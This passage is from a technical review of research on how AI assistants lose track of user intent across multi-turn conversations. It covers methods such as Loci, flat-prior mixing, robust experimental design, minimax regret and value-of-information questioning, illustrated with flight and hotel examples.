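(The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with the full message, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%.) A memory system that stored facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o mini from 53.6% to 56.5%, so the models were not simply forgetting what the user had said.

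The mediator clearly works, but this is weak evidence for the average-user explanation. By the last turn the user has supplied every detail, and models that get the same details in a single list do nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the final answer doesn't fail for lack of information. The published example of the mediator's rules contains nothing about an individual user's habits. Its first rule is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies, which is how one would fix a reliance on earlier answers. The simulated users also all behave in much the same way, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so there were hardly any individual habits to learn.

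They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models as a sign that all models make the same assumptions about the average user. In the data from Laban and colleagues, however, models *kept* roughly 60%, with a range of 50% to 66%. Any habit the models share would produce a similar pattern.

The two explanations may apply at different points in a conversation. An average-user prior plausibly explains what a model guesses in its first reply, while the model's reliance on its own earlier words better explains why it keeps that guess after the user contradicts it.

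### Whether newer models do better

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their simulated users revealed details gradually, changed details they had already given, or switched to a related task. Each kind of change happened twice, and only the final answer counted. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

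| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All of these | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Gradual disclosure lowers GPT-5.5's scores only slightly outside search tasks. In the 2025 tests, it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same mathematics collection. The smaller drop may not reflect progress, because the tests differ. Tack and colleagues revealed details in two steps, while the earlier benchmark revealed almost every detail in a separate turn. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still fell from 94.5% to 69.6% on mathematics in that earlier format. But the number of steps may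 not explain the difference, since GPT-4o in 2025 did about as badly with two pieces as with eight. The software results rest on 50 tasks, so a change from 86% to 80% is three tasks.

Switching tasks was the hardest change for GPT-5.5 in mathematics and database queries, and only part of the difficulty is in inferring what the user wants. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of a mathematics conversation what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two new details and 82% after two switches. When they restated the user's complete current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn of the database conversations, accuracy after a switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the request came in a single message. Other content in the transcript therefore causes some mistakes even when the model has been told what the user wants.

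Spreading a question over several turns also lowers answer quality when the assistant can look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions across several turns and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 17% without a search tool, by 16.3% with a tool that searched using only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% with one that used all the user's messages. In some systems, the search failed because a fragment of a question makes a poor query. In others, the search found the right documents but the model did not combine them.

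Repeated choices test updating more cleanly because every choice is evidence about the same fixed preferences. In the flight-booking task, Qiu and colleagues found that most language models, unlike the Bayesian assistant, improved little after the first round. Training a model to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations helped more than training it on the correct answers. The Bayesian assistant is often wrong early on, so its recommendations also show how a sensible guess changes with new evidence.

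None of these studies includes the leading models of December 2026, so they can't show how much of the loss remains there.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) begins with a conversation that has already failed. The paper's assistant treats each answer as a hard constraint, so misreading one answer can permanently rule out what the user wants. The problem becomes apparent when the user rejects the assistant's proposal, but the rejection doesn't show which turn was at fault.

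Their method, Loci (Localization of Corrupted Inferences), returns to the full list of options and asks, for each one, which recorded constraints would have to be wrong if this were what the user wanted. It gives option x a weight for each constraint i:

Lᵢ(x) = ρ if x satisfies the constraint, and (1 − ρ) × q if it does not

ρ is the assumed probability that the assistant read an answer correctly. q describes how likely a misreading was to produce this particular constraint, and most of the experiments set it to 1. Multiplying the weights for all T constraints by the prior p₀(x), and rescaling over every option except the rejected one, gives a belief b(x):

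b(x) ∝ p₀(x) × L₁(x) × L₂(x) × … × L_T(x)

The score of a constraint is the total belief in the options that it excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every x that violates constraint i

This is the probability that turn i ruled out the true intent.

Suppose a user looking for a flight answers three questions. To the first, the user says "not before 6 p.m.", which the assistant wrongly records as "before 6 p.m.". It correctly records the other two answers, "non-stop" and "under $300". Only flight A satisfies all three constraints, so the assistant proposes it, and the user declines. With ρ = 0.9, q = 1 and an equal prior for every flight, the beliefs are:

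| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Constraints it violates | Product of weights | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 a.m. | 0 | $250 | None | Rejected | 0 |
| B | 7 p.m. | 0 | $280 | Time | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| C | 8 p.m. | 0 | $260 | Time | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| D | 10 a.m. | 1 | $200 | Stops | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| E | 11 a.m. | 0 | $400 | Price | 0.081 | 24.3% |
| F | 9 p.m. | 1 | $220 | Time and stops | 0.009 | 2.7% |

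The time constraint excludes B, C and F, so its score is 51%. The scores for stops and price are 27% and 24%. The three scores add up to 102% because flight F would mean that two answers were wrong, so it is counted twice.

The assistant then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps its constraints and carries on. If it is above the upper threshold, the assistant removes the suspect constraint without asking. If it is in between, the assistant checks with the user. With thresholds of 30% and 80%, this assistant asks about the departure time, learns that this constraint was wrong and removes it. The other two scores are below 30%, so it keeps those constraints, which leaves flights B and C. The repair took one question, and choosing between the two flights takes at most one more.

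Loci found the error here because two flights fit everything except the departure time, not because of how the conversation was worded. If the catalogue had three more cheap morning flights with one stop, the score for "non-stop" would be 58% and the score for the time only 30%. The assistant would check "non-stop" first, learn from the user that it was correct, and then check the time, whose score would have risen to 67%. An assistant that removed the highest-scoring constraint without asking would have discarded a correct constraint. Giving every flight the same starting probability is itself a prior about users, so it ties the assistant's guesses to the contents of the catalogue, which are a poor guide to what people want.

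### How well the repair works

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on the game of 20 Questions, with 21 to 37 possible targets in each of four categories, and corrupted some of the answers. At the highest error rate, each answer had a 50% chance of being corrupted, and failed conversations contained an average of 5.2 constraints, of which 2.7 were wrong. The constraint Loci ranked as most suspect was in fact wrong in 74.4% of these conversations. The best competing method, which counts how many options become possible when each constraint alone is dropped, identified a wrong constraint in 62.8%. A random pick did so in 55%, because about half of the constraints were wrong. When each conversation had exactly one error, the counting method found it slightly more often than Loci (73.7% against 71.9%), and a random pick found it 30% of the time.

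The 74.4% also depends on knowing how often the assistant misreads an answer. Loci was set to the true reliability of 50%. When the researchers set the reliability to 90% instead, the figure dropped to 64.3%, barely above the counting rule. At 90%, each further violated constraint divides an option's weight by nine, so the target is left with almost no weight if several misreadings count against it.

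In a freer version of the game, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and also played the user, and misunderstandings arose without the researchers inserting them. The table shows how many more interactions were needed after the first failure, counting each question, check and wrong guess as one. The last column comes from dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, where the researchers again inserted the errors.

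| Repair method | 20 Questions, inserted errors | 200 bird species, inserted errors | 20 Questions, free-form | Travel dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the latest turn first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Check by the counting rule | 13.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 3.3 |
| Restart | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Loci with two thresholds | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

In free-form conversation, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best rival, depending on the category. Part of this advantage comes from better choices of what to suspect, since Loci still needed 35% to 50% fewer interactions when every method had to check each suspect with the user. The rest comes from skipping checks when the score is very high or very low. The assumed reliability mattered much less here. Average costs stayed between 8.4 and 9.8 for settings from 50% to 95%.

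When an assistant restarts, it loses its correct constraints and can misread the new answers too. If it misreads half of all answers, it will get five in a row right only once in 32 attempts on average. In the travel dialogues, restarting took fewer interactions than either of the other two rival methods, because the assistant had only two or three constraints to recover and the new answers were always reliable. Removing the constraint most likely to be wrong, without asking, took fewer still, at 2.1 interactions. Checking is worthwhile when a lost answer would be hard to recover.

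Laban and colleagues advise users of a failing chatbot to ask it to gather everything the user has said, then paste that into a new conversation. This keeps the user's words and drops most of the assistant's interpretations. The restart in the table drops both, and Morosini and colleagues did not test one that keeps the user's words, so these figures don't contradict the advice.

The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could find its own mistakes. They gave it the questions, the answers and the options that each constraint had kept, and had it rank the turns by how likely each was to contain a mistake. Recovery then took 21.2 interactions on average, roughly the same as starting with the latest turn, compared with 12.5 when Loci ranked the same turns. A model that misinterpreted an answer the first time may well misinterpret it again when reviewing it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, though,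 and the researchers note that a stronger model, or a different one from the model that made the mistake, might do better.

### When the fault is not in any turn

Loci needs a finite list of options that includes what the user wants. The researchers ensured this by excluding travel requests that their database could not satisfy.

Loci assumes that some turn was misread, so each answer the user confirms raises the scores of the rest. In the flight example, this leads to a mistake if the assistant read all three answers correctly, including the departure before 6 p.m. Suppose the user rejects flight A because it leaves from an airport across town, which the catalogue doesn't record. The constraints and the rejection are the same as before, so the scores are too, and the assistant asks about the departure time. The user confirms it. Only D and E are still possible, so the assistant asks about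 stops, and the user confirms that as well. Now E is the only flight left and the score for the price limit reaches 100%, so the assistant removes the limit without asking and offers a $400 flight to someone who asked for one under $300.

Loci also assumes that the user does not change their mind. Morosini and colleagues cut each travel dialogue off before the first revised request, because a later rejection might reflect a new wish instead of an old misunderstanding. Checking with the user could still catch some changes of mind, since a user who no longer needs a non-stop flight would say so. But Loci treats a constraint as settled once the user confirms it, so if the user changes their mind after that, Loci would probably look for the error in the wrong turn.

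## Choosing questions that guard against a wrong prior, and what this costs

The simplest protection is to mix the prior with a flat one. The hotel assistant could keep 90% of its original prior and spread the other 10% evenly over its three intents. The probability of quiet then starts at 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 ÷ 3, or 0.042, instead of 0.01. If the assistant asks about quiet, a user who wants it must give about 3.7 answers on average to reach even odds, down from 5.5.

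This puts users who fit the original prior at a disadvantage. For a user who really does want the lowest price, the starting probability of that preference falls from 0.90 to 0.843, a loss of ln(0.90 ÷ 0.843) = 0.065 nats of log-probability. The odds fall from 9:1 to about 5.4:1, a loss of 0.51 nats of log-odds. One answer about price restores 0.83 nats of log-odds on average, so the loss is equivalent to about 0.6 of an answer.

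### How much flat prior to add

With a flat share λ and N intents, the mixed prior is

mixed P(θ) = (1 − λ) × P(θ) + λ ÷ N

The mixed probability is at least (1 − λ) × P(θ), so mixing lowers any intent's starting log-probability by at most ln(1 ÷ (1 − λ)) nats, or 0.105 nats for a 10% share. The learner still interprets every later answer as before. The mixed probability is also at least λ ÷ N, so every listed intent starts within ln(N ÷ λ) nats of certainty, however bad the original prior was. For three intents and a 10% share, this limit is 3.4 nats, and about four answers would bring the odds to even. The protection is weaker for longer lists. For the 624 possible users in the flight-booking task, the limit is 8.7 nats, which would take more than ten answers of the same quality.

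| Flat share | Starting probability of quiet | Answers needed if the user wants quiet | Loss if the user wants a low price | Average loss if the original prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.042 | 3.7 | 0.065 nats | 0.023 nats |
| 50% | 0.172 | 1.9 | 0.378 nats | 0.235 nats |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.993 nats | 0.741 nats |

Compared with the next 40%, the first 10% saves about as many answers for a user who wants quiet and adds less than half as many for a user who wants a low price.

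These counts assume that the assistant asks about quiet. If it picks questions by expected information gain, it still asks about price first. When every answer is accurate, the assistant with the 10% share switches to quiet after three questions instead of four, and quiet becomes the most probable intent after four answers instead of six.

### Several candidate priors

A designer may have several plausible priors and no way to choose between them. Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, study a learner that starts with equal weight on each prior and updates the weights as answers arrive. They assume error-free answers and count the questions needed to identify the truth.

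If one of k candidate priors is the true one, the expected number of questions under it is at most k times the average over all the candidates, because none of the expected numbers can be negative. The bound relative to a learner that knew the true prior is much looser. Its multiplier includes (k − 1) divided by the smallest probability that the true prior gives to any hypothesis, so a single rare hypothesis can make the guarantee useless.

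The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Cuong and colleagues trained classifiers on seven text-sorting tasks and seven other data sets, using four priors that pulled the weights toward zero with different strengths. They scored each learner by its average accuracy over the first 150 examples.

| Learner | Text tasks | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prior | 83.4 | 77.1 |
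| Equal mixture of the four | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| Worst single prior | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Mixture, with random questions | 78.9 | 74.1 |

The mixture scored less than a point below the best prior, which nobody would have known in advance, and four to nine points above the worst. The worst prior with well-chosen examples also did worse than the mixture with random ones, so at least in these tasks, a poor prior hurt performance more than poor questions did.

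The paper also covers a learner whose single prior is slightly wrong. For one standard method, guaranteed performance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, falls by about 3.3 times the sum of the absolute differences between the assumed and true probabilities. If 11% of users want quiet but the assistant assumes 1% and assigns the other 10 points to price, the differences add up to 0.2, which is enough that the method no longer guarantees any performance.

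Some question scores have no such guarantee. Cuong and colleagues give an example with four hypotheses, where the true prior gives the first two a probability of one half each and the other two zero. One question separates the first two from each other, and a second question separates them from the two impossible hypotheses. If the learner scores questions by how many hypotheses they eliminate, and its prior gives the impossible ones a tiny probability, both questions seem to eliminate two. The learner may then ask the second question, which is useless. Adding a flat share to the prior could cause this error in a learner that counts hypotheses. Expected information gain weights each hypothesis by its probability, so a tiny addition barely changes it.

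### A question that stays informative if the prior is off

A learner can keep its prior and choose questions that would stay informative under nearby priors. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) illustrates this with two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive half the time. Test B is wrong about 18% of the time in either direction. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an expected information gain of 0.22 nats. If the chance is really 30%, test A provides 0.16 nats and test B 0.18. At 70%, test A provides 0.21 and test B 0.18. A doctor who wants the best worst case over that range should choose test B.

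The general rule scores a question by its lowest expected information gain over all priors within a KL divergence ε of the original. That minimum is hard to compute, so Go and Isaac use a close approximation:

robust score = −min over t ≥ 0 of { t × ε + t × ln Σ P(θ) × exp(−D(θ) ÷ t) }

D(θ) measures how much the answers of a user with intent θ would differ from those the learner expects overall. The ordinary score averages D(θ) under the prior. The robust score gives more weight to the intents for which the question reveals least.

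This rule can be cautious in the wrong way, because it guards against asking a question that turns out less useful than expected, not against failing to ask one that a user needs. In the hotel example, nearly all the value of the question about quiet comes from the 1% of users who want quiet. A prior that gives those users no probability is only 0.01 nats from the original, and under it the question has no value. If ε is 0.01 or more, the rule therefore gives the assistant even less reason to ask about quiet.

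### When the response model may be wrong too

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* extends the worst case to the response model. It treats the choice of question as a game in which an opponent may change the joint distribution of intents and answers, within a fixed KL divergence of the learner's model, to make the question as uninformative as possible. Solving the game gives a score called Sibson's α-mutual information:

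I_α(q) = [α ÷ (α − 1)] × ln Σₐ [ Σ P(θ) × P(a | q, θ)^α ]^(1/α)

The inner sum runs over the intents, and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α near 1 means trusting the model, and the score approaches ordinary expected information gain. Lower values allow the opponent larger changes. When α is close to 1, the score is approximately the expected information gain minus (1 − α) ÷ 2 times the variance of the information gained, so it penalizes questions that usually reveal little and occasionally reveal a lot.

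The solution also gives every answer less weight, because the learner multiplies the prior by P(a | q, θ)^α instead of P(a | q, θ). At α = 0.5, a yes to the quiet question doubles the odds of quiet instead of quadrupling them.

The paper tests the method when the response model is wrong. In a regression task whose real measurements had more extreme errors than the learner assumed, lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the error by 4% with optimal questions and by 32% with random ones. The optimal questions had already removed most of the error that lowering α could fix. In a simulated comparison of two product variants, the best α was 0.115, which reduced the error by a third. Lowering α also improved the learner's confidence intervals, which contained the true value far too rarely at α = 1.

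A learner must choose α before it sees any data, and a value suited to one kind of error can work very badly for another. At α = 0.5, the hotel assistant would need about 11 answers about quiet to recover from its prior, instead of 5.5. At 0.056, the best value in the regression task, it would need about 99. The robust score doesn't improve the assistant's choice of questions either, because it ranks the price question above the quiet one at every value of α.

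### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, also weaken the evidence, but let the designer decide which answers to distrust. Their learner updates with

P(θ | q, a) ∝ P(θ) × exp(−ω × loss(θ, q, a))

where the loss measures how badly intent θ accounts for the answer, and the *learning rate* ω sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and a lower ω, it is the tempered update from the maximin method. Other losses give less weight to surprising answers. One multiplies the full weight by

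1 ÷ √(1 + (answer − expected answer)² ÷ width²)

so that an answer five widths from the expected one gets about a fifth of it.

To choose a question, the learner calculates how far each possible answer would move this new posterior from the prior. It then averages these movements, giving most weight to the answers it trusts. Barlas and colleagues call the result the *Gibbs expected information gain*.

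They tested the method with the right model, with corrupted measurements, and with a wrong assumption about random error. In a drug-dosing task with five measurements, it did worse than ordinary question selection when the model was right and usually did best when the model was wrong. When the task was to locate two signal sources, it did about as well as the ordinary method under the right model and better with corrupted measurements. In the experiment closest to eliciting intent, a simulated person chose one basket of goods from each of ten pairs, and a learning rate of 0.6 gave low error in all three conditions.

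The researchers chose learning rates from 0.2 to 1 for different tasks, with some knowledge of what would go wrong. They used 0.2 for drug dosing because half the measurements were likely to be corrupted, which is information a deployed assistant would not have.

Discounting surprising answers is also risky when the prior is wrong, because correct answers are then surprising. In a regression task, Barlas and colleagues placed the true values far from the prior's peak. An existing rule for setting the width narrowed it too quickly, before the learner could predict roughly where the answers would fall. The learner therefore treated good data as corrupted and did worse than an ordinary Bayesian learner. Narrowing the width on a gradual schedule fixed this and often did better than the ordinary learner, but the schedule has three settings of its own.

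In *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025) describe a learner that interprets answers with a loss but predicts them with a more flexible model, called the *designer distribution*. The assistant that assumes a straight-line relationship between noise and annoyance could keep that assumption when drawing conclusions, but choose questions using a model that lets annoyance take any value at each noise level. Barlas and colleagues object that such a learner has inconsistent expectations. That seems acceptable if the flexible model is closer to the truth, although somebody still has to specify it.

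### Asking about the cases that matter

Tang and colleagues leave the updating rule alone and change which cases the learner asks about. They start by splitting its average prediction error into three parts. Take one case, and let b be the error of the best hypothesis on the learner's list and e the further distance from that hypothesis to the learner's own prediction. Then

(b + e)² = b² + e² + 2 × b × e

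The first term, *misspecification bias*, stays the same whatever the learner asks. The second, *estimation bias*, comes from limited or unrepresentative answers. The third is positive when the two errors have the same sign, which Tang and colleagues call *amplification*, and negative when they partly cancel. For example, if the best hypothesis predicts 0.2 too high, the squared error is 0.09 when the learner's prediction is 0.1 above that hypothesis's prediction and 0.01 when it is 0.1 below.

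In the noise example, the average squared error is 0.033. Of this, 0.0125 is error that no straight line could avoid, and 0.021 comes from asking only about the loudest level. The third term averages zero, as it does whenever a learner fits a linear model and compares it with the best linear fit.

Their first new rule, R-I, rewards questions that are representative as well as informative:

score(q) = EIG(q) × [1 − s × D(past questions and q, target cases) ÷ D(past questions, target cases)]

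D measures how different two collections of cases are, and s sets how much weight that difference gets. For a hotel assistant, the target cases could be the rooms available on the user's dates. The second rule, R-IDeA, multiplies the score by a factor meant to favour questions that make the errors cancel. Because the learner has no access to the truth, it trains a second predictor to fit the same answers while disagreeing with the first. The factor is larger where the two predictors disagree by more than a chosen threshold.

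When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks: a regression, locating signal sources, and drug dosing. R-I did better in the regression than either ordinary or random questions. The explanation for these gains is less certain. In the last two tasks, R-IDeA's questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness cannot account for its lead there. In the regression, which fitted a straight line to a quadratic, the amplification term should average zero, so R-IDeA's lead over R-I probably has another cause.

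The results may also depend on what is wrong with the model. Barlas and colleagues tried R-IDeA on their own drug-dosing task, where the problem was in the measurements or the assumed noise. Its error was so high that they left it off the main graph. Sloman and Kaski worked on both papers, so the poor result is unlikely to be due to a test biased against R-IDeA.

Neither rule would find an intent missing from the hotel assistant's list, because both multiply by expected information gain, which is zero for the quiet question in that case.

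### Dropping the probabilities

A designer who has no trustworthy prior can describe the user by a set of possible preference weights without assigning them probabilities, as Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) do in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. Their motivating case is a Los Angeles agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The agency can answer only about ten questions, and a bad recommendation could do serious harm.

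The learner recommends the option x with the smallest *worst-case regret*:

minimize over x: the maximum over weights u and alternatives x′ of (value of x′ under u − value of x under u)

The hotel assistant could give each of four rooms a score out of ten on each feature. The user's weights are at least zero and add up to one.

| Room | Price | Location | Quiet | Worst-case regret before any answer |
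|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Central | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Without any answers, the assistant recommends the compromise. If the original prior is right and each user cares about only one feature, the compromise gives 6 points, while the cheap room would have averaged 9.2. The guarantee therefore lowers the average score by 3.2 points but halves the largest possible regret.

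Recovery is quick if the answers are accurate. Suppose the user says they prefer the quiet room to the cheap one, and then to the central one. Quiet must then have at least as much weight as each of the other features. The assistant recommends the quiet room, with a worst-case regret of 1.33. Two answers are enough whether one user in ten wants quiet or one in a million, because the method doesn't use those frequencies.

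To allow for mistakes, Vayanos and colleagues let each answer contradict the true values by some amount, with a limit Γ on the total. With a limit of 2 points in the example, the assistant still recommends the peaceful room, but its worst-case regret rises to 2. The limit protects only against mistakes between options that the user values almost equally. If someone who cares only about quiet clicks on the cheap room by accident, the error is 8 points, which permanently rules out the correct weights.

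The learner picks questions that minimize the worst-case regret of the eventual recommendation, assuming the user gives the least helpful answers. A variant maximizes the worst-case value instead. The exact problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and the version that adapts to each answer uses an approximation. In simulations, the approach beat earlier ones on worst-case rank, regret and value. Because it optimizes those quantities, the result is little evidence of how well it works for the average user.

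### Whether another question is worth the user's time

None of these rules asks whether the user would rather just have an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the benefit of a question with the effort of answering it. The learner works out the value of its best action now, and the expected value of its best action after hearing the reply:

net value of q = Σₐ P(a | q) × (best expected value after a) − (best expected value now) − c

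Here c is the penalty for asking one question. The learner asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a net value above zero. Information that could not change the action is worth nothing, and a question that might prevent a serious mistake is worth more than one about a trivial choice.

Under a confident wrong prior, this rule can lead the assistant to ask nothing. Suppose the hotel assistant earns one point for the right booking and nothing for a wrong one. Price remains the most probable intent after any one answer to any question, so every question has a value of zero and the assistant books the cheapest room without asking. A 10% flat share does not help, because the share must exceed 35% before the price question has any value. Looking two questions ahead works better, since two noes about price would change the booking. By the assistant's own beliefs,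 the option of asking both questions is worth 0.022 points. However, Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead.

In their experiments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probabilities in four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. These are the scores for Gemini on the guessing and diagnosis tasks combined, after subtracting the cost of questions:

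| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the rule did worse than asking nothing, which was the best alternative. A learner with accurate beliefs asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it shouldn't lose by asking. The loss therefore suggests that the model misjudged the user's intent or likely replies. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

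The rule needs no tuned threshold, but someone must express the value of each outcome and the penalty for asking a question in the same units. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, while a real user may find the tenth more annoying than the first. The burden of a question can also depend on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need the same person's help. An agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves that person free to help with another task.

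### Inferring from similar users or asking this one

Treating time as a cost can hurt atypical users even when the prior is right. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a system that can either ask about a preference or infer it from similar users. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from the group on each preference with probability p. The system asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is

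n − k − B

so one question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Take ten preferences, a majority of 90% and p = 0.1. These are the average utilities:

| Questions | Majority user | Minority user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Asking no questions is the best policy on average, but it leaves minority users with almost nothing they wanted. Asking two questions would make them six times better off and everyone else about two points worse off. Park and colleagues prove that, for some numbers of preferences, if the minority is small enough, asking nothing is optimal no matter how closely users follow their groups.

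A wrong prior adds to this. If the minority is 30% of users, asking two questions gives an average of 6.8, and asking none gives 6.6. A system whose prior puts the figure at 10% still asks nothing, so it never collects the answers that could correct that prior.

A designer can give more weight to badly served users by maximizing the average of U^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), where U is a user's utility and a higher γ means more concern about inequality. The system may then hedge by combining features that appeal to both groups, as in the compromise room. It may also ask more questions. In the model, though, with enough concern for the worst case it goes back to asking none, because a user for whom every guess is wrong has a utility of zero however many questions it asks.

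The result changes when the penalty for asking a question is smaller. Park and colleagues used data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average utility. With γ at 5 the best number was nine, and with γ at 10 it was all ten. So whether concern for atypical users leads to more questions or fewer can depend on the relative penalty for asking.

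### Comparing the methods

| Method | Protects against | Price | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a flat share λ | Too little probability on a listed intent | At most ln(1 ÷ (1 − λ)) nats | A list that includes the intent, and λ |
| Mixture of priors (Cuong and colleagues) | Picking the wrong one of several priors | Under a point of accuracy in tests, though the bounds are loose | Candidate priors, one of them good |
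| Worst nearby prior (Go and Isaac) | Questions that are informative only if the prior is exact | Can avoid questions about rare intents | How far off the prior may be |
| *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* | Joint errors in prior and response model | Weaker evidence from every answer | α |
| Loss-based updating (Barlas and colleagues) | Corrupted answers, wrong assumptions about random error | Can learn more slowly when the model is right | The loss and its learning rate |
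| R-I and R-IDeA (Tang and colleagues) | Conclusions that fit only the questions asked | Some information per question, and more tuning | The cases to predict, and the settings |
| Minimax regret (Vayanos and colleagues) | The worst case within a set of weights | Lower average value when a good prior exists, and heavy computation | The set of weights, and a limit on errors |
| Value of information (Dong and colleagues) | Wasting the user's time | Can stop too early under a confident wrong prior | The value of outcomes and the cost of questions |
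| Inequality-averse questioning (Park and colleagues) | Poor service for atypical users | Usually more questions or worse guesses for typical users | The mix of users, and γ |

These protections can work against each other. With a 10% flat share and α = 0.5, the hotel assistant would need 7.5 answers about quiet to reach even odds, compared with 3.7 with the flat share alone and 5.5 with no protection. Raising the flat share to 50% would reduce the 7.5 answers to 3.8. It would also lower the odds of price from 9:1 to 1.6:1, and at α = 0.5 a user who wants the lowest price would need to give about four extra answers to restore the 9:1 odds.
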